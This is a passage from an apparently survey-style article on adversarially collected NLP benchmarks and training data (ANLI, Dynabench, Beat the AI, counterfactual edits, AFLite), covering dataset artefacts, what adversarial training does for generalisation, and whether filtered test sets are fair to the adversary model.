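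ANLI has artefacts of its own. A RoBERTa model trained only on hypotheses from SNLI and MultiNLI did no better than guessing on ANLI, so the clues it had learned from those datasets no longer worked. But after training on ANLI's hypotheses too, it scored 9 to 16 points above guessing. In rounds 2 and 3 it came within three points of the full model, which also saw the passages. Nie and colleagues concluded that the test items were very difficult. Their method of choosing items also narrowed the gap, because it lowered the score of any full model resembling the adversary.

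Models trained on ANLI scored three to five points lower on the reserved writers' items than on the whole test set, a difference Nie and colleagues call negligible. But models that had not trained on ANLI did about equally well on both, so the reserved writers' items were probably no harder. The gap more likely arose because the trained models had learned the other writers' habits, though it is much smaller than the gap Geva and colleagues found for OpenBookQA.

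### Newer models on ANLI

Large language models took several years to do well on ANLI without training on it. In 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that every GPT-3 model except the largest was at chance, even with worked examples in the prompt. On round 3, the largest closed almost half the gap between chance and the best score at the time. In late 2024, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues found in *Lost in Inference* that even Llama 3.1 405B did not exceed 70% on that round. They also noted that GPT-3's was the only major language model release to include an NLI score.

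*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) tested eight language models on all three rounds. Grok 4.7 averaged 77.9% on a subset, Qwen3.8-27B 75.2%, GPT-4o 71.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 57.7%. Only Grok reasoned before answering, so some of the others could probably do better. On round 3 alone, the best result from six small and medium-sized open models in *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) was 66.8, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

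Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested whether models could do without information that a person would need. They deleted every noun and measured how much of a model's lead over guessing remained:

*R* = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (original score − chance).

Qwen3.8-27B kept 63% of its lead on MultiNLI and 29% on ANLI. All the models that answered directly showed a similar contrast, keeping 36% to 72% on MultiNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. This suggests that ANLI has fewer clues that remain when the nouns are removed. The contrast may also reflect ANLI's longer passages, where the answer more often depends on a name or a date. Grok kept similar shares on the two datasets, 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI.

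To rule out memorisation, they had two other language models write new pairs about recent events. One set followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and the other avoided the best-known clues. Volunteers checked the labels. With nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their lead on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis instead deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", the order of the two sets reversed in all seven models they tested.

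This is good evidence that prompted models can use the clues in MultiNLI's style of writing, even on items they can't have seen. It doesn't show that they depend on those clues when the sentences are intact. On complete pairs without the usual clues, the models scored 93% to 98%. The two sets also differed in other ways, such as the length of the hypotheses.

### Dynabench

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, put the procedure on a public website where people could write questions to fool current models. They pointed out that benchmarks quickly became outdated. The creators of GLUE, a set of language tasks, thought existing methods could not solve it, but models reached human scores within a year. The same generation of models still failed simple challenge sets. Kiela and colleagues therefore argued that a benchmark should keep changing, with each round of questions targeting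 the best models so far.

The main measure was the validated error rate, which is the number of errors that people confirmed divided by the number of items. The website launched with four tasks.

| Task | Rounds | Items | Validated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Reading comprehension | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

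Kiela and colleagues said these rates clearly showed that language processing was "far from solved". But the rates measure how often models fail when people are trying to make them fail, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. They also depend on how researchers count attempts. For example, ANLI supplied over 99% of the NLI items, yet Nie and colleagues had reported a confirmed error rate of only 9.5% for ANLI.

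A changing benchmark makes scores from different years hard to compare. Kiela and colleagues replied that machine translation contests already used new test sets every year and researchers had coped. Models might also start failing again on old weaknesses while writers concentrated on new ones, so Kiela and colleagues recommended testing on every round so far. They also conceded that the method suited tasks with a clear right answer better than tasks in which a model writes freely.

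Cost was another objection. Each checked item cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and $1.00 for ANLI. Kiela and colleagues thought the extra expense could pay for itself if the benchmarks lasted longer, but they expected the expense to grow as models became harder to fool.

*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022) shows how laborious it had become to write questions that fool a model. The three, who all had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing, wrote 100 questions against a fixed reading comprehension model for a Dynabench contest. Working alone, they needed nearly 26 minutes for each question that fooled it. ANLI's crowd workers had averaged under five minutes per confirmed error, though on a different task.

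The website also marked some of the model's wrong answers as correct, because it accepted any answer that shared enough words with the question writer's. When asked what a film producer was working on, the model named *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, but the right answer was a sequel to it. Romero Diaz and colleagues counted ten failures that the website missed in this way, alongside 45 that it recorded. They began to exploit the model's preference for short answers by asking for things like the "full location" of a story. They admitted that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little use in real life.

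Researchers have used the data as a fixed benchmark more than they have adopted the idea of a test that keeps changing. Kiela and colleagues had started a fourth round of NLI questions by 2021, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis still used the original three rounds in 2026. Perez and colleagues likewise used the third round of ANLI and *Beat the AI*, which formed Dynabench's first reading comprehension round.

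Some researchers have replaced the writers with software. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) tests whether imitations of earlier human attacks can prepare models for later ones. In *VAULT* (2025), one language model writes NLI hypotheses and three others check them. Using software makes items cheaper, but models may again learn to recognise the software's style, as BERT did with SWAG.

### Abusive messages, reviews and photographs

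Researchers had applied the method to abusive language before ANLI. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Emily Dinan and colleagues had people write offensive messages that a classifier would accept as safe. The messages contained less swearing than those in existing datasets and relied on figurative language, negation or knowledge the reader had to supply. Classifiers trained on them became harder to fool.

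Bertie Vidgen and colleagues later ran the four rounds of hate speech collection on Dynabench. Vidgen's team hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers, as Kiela and colleagues describe. In the last three rounds, the analysts also made small edits to about half of their entries so that the correct label changed, much as Gardner and colleagues did for contrast sets. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and outperformed the models HateCheck's creators had tested.

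For DynaSent, Christopher Potts and colleagues collected positive, negative and neutral sentences. They compared people who wrote sentences from scratch with people who edited a sentence from a real review. The edited sentences were more varied in their language, and Kiela and colleagues considered editing the better approach. Editing also addresses the problem of unnatural questions, since each item begins as something a customer wrote.

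Dynabench itself started with English text only. AdVQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, later extended the method to images.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test intended to have questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity’s First Exam*). The researchers began with popular social media posts about elementary mistakes by new models, then wrote their own questions. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front with no steam rising from them.

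Each starting question, or seed, had to test a single skill, be easy to explain, and be easy to solve without expertise. A model's failure on it also had to look absurd. At least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

That last condition is weaker than it may sound. Five models with four tries each give 20 answers, and one mistake is enough. If every model had a 5% chance of error on each try, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake would be

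1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

So a question can easily qualify even if all five models nearly always answer it correctly. In ANLI's test sets, by contrast, the adversary had got every item wrong.

Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family consists of a seed question and three versions with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Google also opened a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the best models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

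Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When a family of question variants counted only if a model answered consistently across all of them and across repeated tries, the five averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%. Each of the five got the right answer at least some of the time in every family, so their remaining failures were mostly lapses on tasks they could do.

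A stricter rule lowers any score that is not already 100%, even if the model's answers stay the same. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and sixteen in a row 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). If the mistakes all fall on the same few questions, the score drops much less. The strict score therefore helps show how mistakes are distributed, which matters to anyone who wants to run a model thousands of times without checking it. It does not estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already caused a failure.

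Consistency is also a poor test for artefacts. If all four versions of a question contain the same clue, a model can follow a shortcut and be right every time. Changing the wording or layout exposes only the shortcuts that depend on the original wording or layout. An inconsistent model isn't necessarily using a shortcut either, since it may misread a picture on some tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

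## Whether training on adversarial data helps on other data

Researchers also use adversarial items as training data. If shortcuts give wrong answers in training, a model should have to learn something closer to the task itself, and so do better on data that other people made in other ways. The results so far offer this idea little support. Filtering SNLI with AFLite raised scores on HANS but hardly changed them on other tests, and training on Adversarial NLI barely changed scores on SNLI and MultiNLI.

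A model trained on adversarial data may do better on another adversarial test set simply because people who are trying to fool a model write in similar ways. A lower score on the original test set isn't necessarily bad, since the model may have stopped using an artefact that raised its score there. The best evidence would be a gain on unrelated datasets whose writers never saw a model's predictions. The model also has to be compared with one trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, because more data of any kind usually helps.

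### Three adversaries of rising strength

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, collected three sets of reading comprehension questions, each written against a stronger model: BiDAF, BERT and then RoBERTa, which had F1 scores of 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 on SQuAD. Workers read a SQuAD passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. If the model's answer overlapped enough with theirs, they had to try again. Each set has 10,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions.

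For comparison, the researchers took 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. They trained models on each of the four sets, ten times each, and tested them on six datasets. One was DROP, a test of counting and arithmetic whose creators had also used BiDAF as an adversary. Another was Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The table shows RoBERTa's average F1 scores.

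| Training questions | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

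Training on any of the three adversarial sets improved RoBERTa's score on every adversarial test, by 3 to 19 points. On questions written against RoBERTa, it scored 41.0 after training on questions of the same kind and 39.9 after training on questions written against BiDAF, much the weakest of the three adversaries. The adversarial questions must therefore have had something in common besides the weaknesses of one model. For one thing, they copied less of the passage than SQuAD questions did, so matching words was less useful. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 2.0 to 2.2 words in the adversarial sets, compared with 3.0 in SQuAD.

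RoBERTa did worse on SQuAD after adversarial training, and the drop was larger when the adversary was stronger. Of the six test sets, only Natural Questions was both collected without an adversary and built differently from SQuAD. On Natural Questions, RoBERTa gained 4.1 points from training on questions written against BiDAF and lost 1.2 points from training on those written against RoBERTa. BERT's results ranged from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 5.8.

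A strong adversary may push writers towards unusual questions, which would explain the decline, but it may also lead them to write more faulty ones. In the development and test sets, none of three other people could match the writer's answer on 12% of the questions written against BiDAF, 15% against BERT and 17% against RoBERTa. The researchers removed these questions from the test sets but didn't check the training sets, which probably contain similar shares of them.

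Combining adversarial data with ordinary data removed the drop in SQuAD scores. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD after training on all 87,599 of its training questions, and 86.5 to 86.7 when Bartolo and colleagues added any one of the adversarial sets. Adding a set also raised the model's score by 16 to 19 points on the questions written to fool RoBERTa.

The older BiDAF model learned almost nothing from adversarial questions. After training on questions written to fool it, it scored 11.6 on test questions of the same kind, compared with 15.7 after training on ordinary SQuAD questions. A model evidently has to be fairly capable to benefit from such data.

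### A randomised study

The ordinary questions in *Beat the AI* came from SQuAD, so different workers had written them several years earlier. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed these differences by assigning workers at random. Their study involved 984 people, 741 of whom wrote questions. It took seven months and cost about $50,000.

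One group of writers tried to fool BERT, another ELECTRA, and a third wrote ordinary questions without seeing a model. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions about each passage they saw. Everyone received the same base pay, but writers who faced a model earned an extra 15 cents for each question it got wrong.

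The researchers then built three matched training sets from the BERT and ordinary groups. The first contained the adversarial questions that had fooled BERT. For each passage, the second contained the same number of questions picked at random from all five adversarial questions, and the third contained the same number of random ordinary questions. Each set had about 11,300 training questions. The researchers did the same for ELECTRA, with about 14,600 questions per set, and trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on every set.

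The table shows RoBERTa's exact-match scores, the percentage of its answers that matched the reference answer word for word, after training on the BERT sets. The last five rows cover twelve outside datasets from a 2019 contest on generalisation in reading comprehension.

| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random adversarial questions | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
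| *Beat the AI*, against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| *Beat the AI*, against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| *Beat the AI*, against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| Natural Questions | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of the other eight | 35.8 | 40.1 | 43.0 |

Training RoBERTa on the fooling questions instead of ordinary ones raised its scores on the *Beat the AI* tests by 6.3 to 10.2 points but lowered them on eleven of the twelve outside datasets. The exception was DROP, which is itself adversarial. On the outside datasets, training on random adversarial questions gave better results than training on the fooling ones, but still worse results than training on ordinary questions on nine of the twelve. The average scores across all twelve were 38.0 for fooling questions, 42.6 for random adversarial questions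 and 43.9 for ordinary questions.

Writing questions to fool a model lowered scores by 1.3 points on average, and keeping only those that succeeded lowered them by another 4.6. Most of the drop therefore came from the selection. On the *Beat the AI* tests, training on the random adversarial questions helped about as much as training on the fooling ones. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. But the two sets differ less than their names suggest. Their passages had at least about two and a half fooling questions each, so at least half of the "random" questions must have fooled BERT too.

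Adding the fooling questions to existing data also hurt performance. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the twelve datasets after training on 23,100 existing questions from a version of Natural Questions. Adding the ordinary questions raised this to 47.7 and adding the random adversarial ones raised it to 47.0, but adding the fooling ones lowered it to 42.2. The three types ranked the same way, with smaller gaps, in the sets written against ELECTRA, where RoBERTa averaged 43.4 with fooling questions, 45.0 with random adversarial ones and 45.6 with ordinary ones.

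The mixture of questions may be part of the explanation. In development sets of equal size, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 random adversarial questions and 50 that fooled BERT. BERT seems to have been good at finding dates, so writers trying to fool it had little reason to ask for them. They asked for numerical reasoning more often, in 18 of 100 random adversarial questions and 11 of 100 that fooled BERT, compared with 7 of 100 ordinary ones. This mixture would help on DROP and could hurt on datasets full of names and dates.

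Another part may be faulty questions, because a question with a wrong answer key usually counts as fooling the model. The fooling set made up about 27% of the BERT group's questions. If 5% of the group's questions were faulty and all of those fooled BERT, they would make up 18% of the fooling set. Workers checked only about a fifth of all the questions. The researchers discarded everything by writers who failed this check too often, but many individual mistakes probably remained.

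### Gains from 2,000 checked questions

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison and got the opposite result. They also assigned workers at random, used Wikipedia passages and tested on the same twelve outside datasets. Their training sets were much smaller, at 2,000 questions each, and three other people checked every question.

ELECTRA averaged an F1 of 58.8 on the twelve outside datasets after training on the adversarial questions and 52.0 after training on the ordinary ones. The adversarial questions led to higher scores on all twelve, though the gain on SQuAD was only 0.1 points. Much of the difference came from SearchQA and DROP, with gains of 20.1 and 15.3 points. The average gain on the other ten was 4.7 points. When the researchers added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set, the overall advantage shrank to 4.0 points.

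They don't report how much these scores vary between training runs, and some look unstable. Across the twenty ways they collected training data, ELECTRA's SearchQA score ranged from 16.5 to 37.4, and both extremes came from data collected without an adversary. A gain on all twelve datasets is unlikely to be pure luck, but its size is uncertain.

Only 1.86% of the adversarial questions fooled the adversary, a version of ELECTRA with extra training to resist such attacks, so the benefit must have come mostly from how people write when they are trying to fool a model. In fifteen other versions of the adversarial task, writers could edit questions suggested by software. This raised the share of questions that fooled the adversary to as much as 9.5%, but none of the fifteen resulting training sets led to a score above 58.8 on the outside datasets. The suggestions may have made the questions more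 alike, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of fooling the model, but it fits Kaushik and colleagues' finding that questions that fool the model are no more useful than those that don't.

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) added a larger amount of adversarial data to SQuAD, which also seemed to help. RoBERTa averaged 60.9 on six of the twelve datasets when trained on SQuAD alone, and 64.2 when trained on SQuAD plus all 30,000 *Beat the AI* questions. About half of that gain came from better scores on one of the six, Natural Questions. But the experiment didn't test adding 30,000 ordinary questions instead, so the gain could have come from having more data.

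*Models in the Loop* also tests for a shortcut more directly, using Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, which catch models that look for words shared with the question. Adding the same 30,000 questions to SQuAD raised BERT's score on this test from 73.7 to 80.1, RoBERTa's from 82.4 to 83.4 and ELECTRA's from 85.0 to 86.1. BERT's score on ordinary SQuAD questions also rose by three points, so part of its gain was probably a general improvement. Adversarial training made little difference to this shortcut for the two stronger models, and changing from BERT to a newer model helped more.

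### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

A single round of adversarial data collection may be too short a trial, because writers can concentrate on whatever one model gets wrong. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied what happens over many rounds. To make this practical, they limited natural language inference to ten paragraphs from old books and two labels, entailed and not entailed.

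Three separate groups of workers wrote hypotheses about these paragraphs over twenty rounds. The first group worked without a model. The second worked against a RoBERTa model that never changed, and the third against one that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses. At least three other workers labelled each hypothesis, and between 6,911 and 7,684 per group remained after this check.

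The main test was a set of about 1,000 hypotheses on the same paragraphs. Three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote them without a model. They intended them to be hard, and people got 93.2% right.

For the first four rounds, the ordinary hypotheses produced the best model. Its accuracy then levelled off while the others kept improving. After twenty rounds, the model trained on hypotheses written against the changing adversary scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary hypotheses, so the latter scored about 79%. The model trained on hypotheses written against the unchanging adversary scored between the two. The order was the same for ALBERT, a different model that no writer had faced, but the gap was smaller. ALBERT scored 85.8% with the changing adversary's data, 84.6% with the unchanging adversary's and 83.1% with the ordinary hypotheses.

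The adversarial hypotheses also contained fewer clues. A hypothesis-only model scored 75.4% on the ordinary data and about 70% on either adversarial set. Hypotheses whose words nearly all appeared in the paragraph were true 54.2% of the time in the ordinary data and 47.3% in the data from the changing adversary. The adversarial hypotheses were longer and more varied. Each one cost about twice as much to collect, but since the ordinary data had stopped helping, buying more of it would probably not have closed the gap.

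These results are all for new hypotheses about paragraphs that the models had already seen hundreds of times in training. When Wallace and colleagues tested the final models on HANS and MultiNLI, all three did about equally well, and no better than the RoBERTa model they had started from. Twenty rounds of adversarial data improved the models' inference on the ten training paragraphs but not on other data, though ten paragraphs may have been too few to expect broader improvement.

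### Why the studies disagree

The number of rounds can't explain why *Models in the Loop* disagrees with Kaushik and colleagues, since both used adversaries that never changed. Data collected with Wallace and colleagues' unchanging adversary also beat ordinarily collected data in the end, so retraining the adversary helps but isn't essential.

The amount of data doesn't provide a simple explanation either. *Models in the Loop* suggests that adversarial questions help most when data are scarce, because each question adds more variety. Wallace and colleagues found the reverse: ordinary data worked better at first, and adversarial data worked better later. They suggest that a small set of varied, difficult examples is hard to learn from.

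Much of Wallace and colleagues' result comes from their choice of test. A difficult test on familiar paragraphs favours the kind of examples the adversarial writers supplied, and the advantage disappeared on other datasets. But the choice of test does not explain why the two reading comprehension studies reached conflicting results on the same twelve outside datasets.

How much of the training data people checked is a more promising explanation for the conflicting results. Wallace and colleagues had people check every training item, as did *Models in the Loop*, and both found an advantage for adversarial data. Kaushik and colleagues had about a fifth checked and found a loss, which was largest for the questions that fooled the model, where mistakes are probably most common. In *Beat the AI*, the loss on SQuAD grew with the share of questions that other people couldn't answer.

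Faulty questions can't be the full explanation, because they should lower scores on every test, and the same questions raised RoBERTa's scores on other adversarial sets. The mixture of questions must matter too. The strength of the model that writers try to fool may also matter. Writers fooled Kaushik and colleagues' BERT with roughly 27% of their questions and the strengthened ELECTRA with under 2%, and when a model is easy to fool, they can earn their bonuses by repeating one trick. None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so this remains a guess.

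The models fine-tuned in these experiments all date from 2020 or earlier. Current models are trained on far more varied text and may already have most of the abilities that RoBERTa gained from adversarial questions. They may also have more ability to lose when fine-tuned on a flawed training set, as the Qwen model did in Qiu and colleagues' experiment.

### Editing an item until its answer changes

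Workers can also create training items that discourage shortcuts without using an adversary model. They edit an existing item just enough to change its answer, producing what researchers call counterfactually augmented data. The method resembles Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, but crowd workers do the editing and the items are for training. If two items with different labels differ by only a few words, a model has to learn how those words affect the label to get both right.

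Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected such edits for film reviews and for SNLI. According to *PairCFR* (2024), which reuses the data, the sets contain 2,440 reviews with one edited version each and 2,266 sentence pairs with four each. For SNLI, workers sometimes edited the premise and sometimes the hypothesis. The table shows accuracy on the original and edited test pairs for each choice of training data.

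| Training data | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 pairs, four fifths of them edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With the same amount of data, training on edited pairs instead of original ones raised accuracy by 20 points on edited premises and lowered it by about four on original pairs. Even training on 500,000 original pairs did not match this performance on edited premises. The edits also made labels harder to predict from the hypothesis alone. A hypothesis-only model scored 69% on SNLI after ordinary training, but 44% after training on a mixture of original and edited pairs. When workers edit a premise, the same hypothesis appears with two different labels, so its wording no longer predicts which one is correct.

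But the same workers' habits shaped both the edited training and test pairs. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether the benefit carried over to unedited data. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 mixed pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs without their edited versions.

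On MultiNLI, the model trained on the mixed pairs did no better than one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. It did beat the model trained on only the 1,700 originals, so the edits helped as extra data. Results were similar on most of the diagnostic tests, with one exception. When the test hypotheses ended with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true", the model trained on edits did worse than both of the others. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Workers in a hurry may have changed labels by adding "not", the same habit that had created the artefact in SNLI.

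The mixed set was also less varied, with about 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, because an edited sentence repeats most of the original. Daniel Khashabi and colleagues had similar results in 2020 with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Edited questions were useful if they were cheaper to produce than new ones, but had no advantage when the two datasets were equal in size and cost.

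Looser edits may lose less variety than minimal ones. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used software to rewrite film reviews more freely while reversing their opinion, and the results trained sentiment classifiers better than minimal edits did. The rewritten reviews still had to stay fairly close to the originals to be useful.

### Comparisons with equal amounts of data

The table below covers the studies that compared adversarial, edited or filtered training data with about the same amount of ordinary data. The AFLite rows compare the data it selected with random samples of the same size.

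| Task | Method | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Writing against three adversaries (*Beat the AI*) | 10,000 questions each | RoBERTa gained 3 to 19 points on adversarial tests and lost 3 to 11 on SQuAD. Natural Questions changed by −1 to +4. |
| Reading comprehension | Keeping questions that fooled BERT (Kaushik and colleagues) | 11,300 questions each | RoBERTa gained 6 to 10 points on adversarial tests and did worse on 11 of 12 outside datasets. |
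| Reading comprehension | Random questions written against BERT (Kaushik and colleagues) | 11,300 questions each | RoBERTa gained 8 to 11 points on adversarial tests and did worse on 9 of 12 outside datasets. |
| Reading comprehension | Writing against ELECTRA, all questions checked (*Models in the Loop*) | 2,000 questions each | ELECTRA did better on all 12 outside datasets, by 7 points on average. |
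| NLI | Three rounds of writing against a model (Nie and colleagues) | Adversarial pairs in place of some SNLI and MultiNLI pairs | RoBERTa gained 27 points on the first round's development set. SNLI and MultiNLI changed by half a point or less. |
| NLI | Twenty rounds against a changing adversary (Wallace and colleagues) | About 7,000 hypotheses each | RoBERTa made 26% fewer errors on the same ten paragraphs, with no clear difference on HANS or MultiNLI. |
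| NLI | Minimal edits, tested on edited pairs (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton) | 8,300 pairs each | Accuracy rose 20 points on edited premises and fell 4 on original pairs. |
| NLI | Minimal edits, tested elsewhere (Huang and colleagues) | 8,300 pairs each | RoBERTa did no better on MultiNLI and worse on added negation. |
| NLI | AFLite (Le Bras and colleagues) | 182,000 pairs each | RoBERTa gained 25 to 38 points on misleading HANS pairs. Seven other tests changed by −3 to +11. |
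| Image classification | AFLite (Le Bras and colleagues) | 40% of ImageNet each | EfficientNet-B7 gained 2 points on ImageNet-A and lost 15 on ordinary photographs. |

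## Whether adversarial test sets are fair to other models and to people

A test set built to be hard for one model may be a poor way to compare that model with others. The adversary model may get an unfairly low score, and a better model may find clues that the adversary model missed. Wrong answer keys can also accumulate in the set, which is unfair to every model and person taking the test.

### The penalty for the adversary model

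When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with RoBERTa's own features, RoBERTa's lead over weaker models shrank, which hinted that filtering penalises the model used to do it. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) looked for the same effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 pretrained models with between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They used each model in turn as the adversary on each of four datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

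Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite to filter test items without training on them. In each round, they trained simple classifiers on the adversary's features for the training items, as usual. They then ran these classifiers on the test items and removed every item predicted reliably enough. With most adversaries, the first round removed more than half of the test items. They scored all 18 models on the remaining items, using copies they had trained separately from the ones that supplied the features.

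Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder test sets. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MultiNLI test set, but after the strongest adversary, a large version of DeBERTa, had filtered it, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about a third. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models still scored well above chance after filtering.

Filtering also hurt the model used as the adversary more than it hurt other models. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test set with its rank on the set filtered with that model. Nearly every model fell, usually by several places, and none rose. The few that stayed put included the weakest models, which were already at the bottom of the ranking.

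The other models changed places too, especially on SNLI and MultiNLI. Some of this may be chance, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 1,000 items remain and the models score about 40%. Each score then has a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) = 0.015, or 1.5 points.

Chance can't explain why none of the adversary models rose in the ranking, because it would have raised some and lowered others. It could still have reordered many of the eighteen models, since they span ten points and neighbouring models are only about 0.6 points apart on average.

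Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about test sets that people write. Adversarial NLI and the *Beat the AI* questions were hard for all the models they tested. RoBERTa scored well below chance on the two rounds of Adversarial NLI that people had written against it, while most other models scored near chance. This looks like the same penalty, but only two of the 18 models, BERT and RoBERTa, had been adversaries for these datasets. Neither was among the strongest models, and in the filtering experiments the strongest adversaries had distorted the rankings most. Paying people to write a new test set against each of the 18 models would have been very expensive.

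The simplest precaution is to leave the adversary model out of the comparison, and Phang and colleagues advise against using that model to measure how hard a test is. But models that resemble the adversary may share some of its penalty, and excluding the adversary doesn't correct for that.

### A judges' exam filtered against one model

A stronger model may also be able to use clues that the adversary could not. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on 11,990 multiple-choice questions that Ukraine has published for candidate appeal-court judges. Each has four options and an official answer. One question is about what a person under 14 may do independently. In English translation, the right answer is "Perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong answer is "Perform various everyday transactions".

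Ovcharov used Claude Haiku 4.5 to find questions that a model could answer from the options alone. He gave Haiku each set of options in eight random orders, without the question, and removed the item if Haiku chose the right option at least five times. Random guessing would reach that threshold on 2.7% of items. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 items, compared with an expected 0.2 items from guessing. The filter kept 8,128 items, or 68% of the exam. On these, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question, below the 25% expected from guessing.

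Ovcharov then showed the options to 18 other models. Many models favour one position in a list, and the right answer in the filtered set is option A 29.0% of the time, so a model can beat 25% without reading anything. To correct for this, let *q*(*j*) be the share of a model's answers at position *j* and *g*(*j*) the share of right answers there. The model's habit alone would earn

habit score = Σ *q*(*j*) × *g*(*j*), summed over the four positions.

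| Model | Blind score on the filtered set | Habit score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B beat chance only because it answered A 92% of the time. The 13 models not in the table scored at most 3.1 points above what their habits of favouring certain answer letters would produce. So the filtered set contained few artefacts that most models could exploit, but GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could still answer about half of it correctly without seeing the questions.

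The filter removed many of the items that were easiest to guess. On a sample of the rejected ones, GPT-5.6's blind score was 78.9%, which implies about 60% on the whole exam. Removing a third of the exam therefore lowered the model's blind score by only about nine points.

Haiku scores below chance because of how the items were selected. The filter kept items on which Haiku tended to prefer a wrong option, and a model with similar preferences will tend to choose the same wrong option. Ten of the first twelve models that Ovcharov tested agreed with Haiku's blind choice 42% to 53% of the time, whereas unrelated choices would agree 25% of the time. GPT-5.6 agreed only 35% of the time. The filtering tended to lower scores more for models that agreed with Haiku more often, but much of that relationship comes from one unusual model, Llama 3.1 8B.

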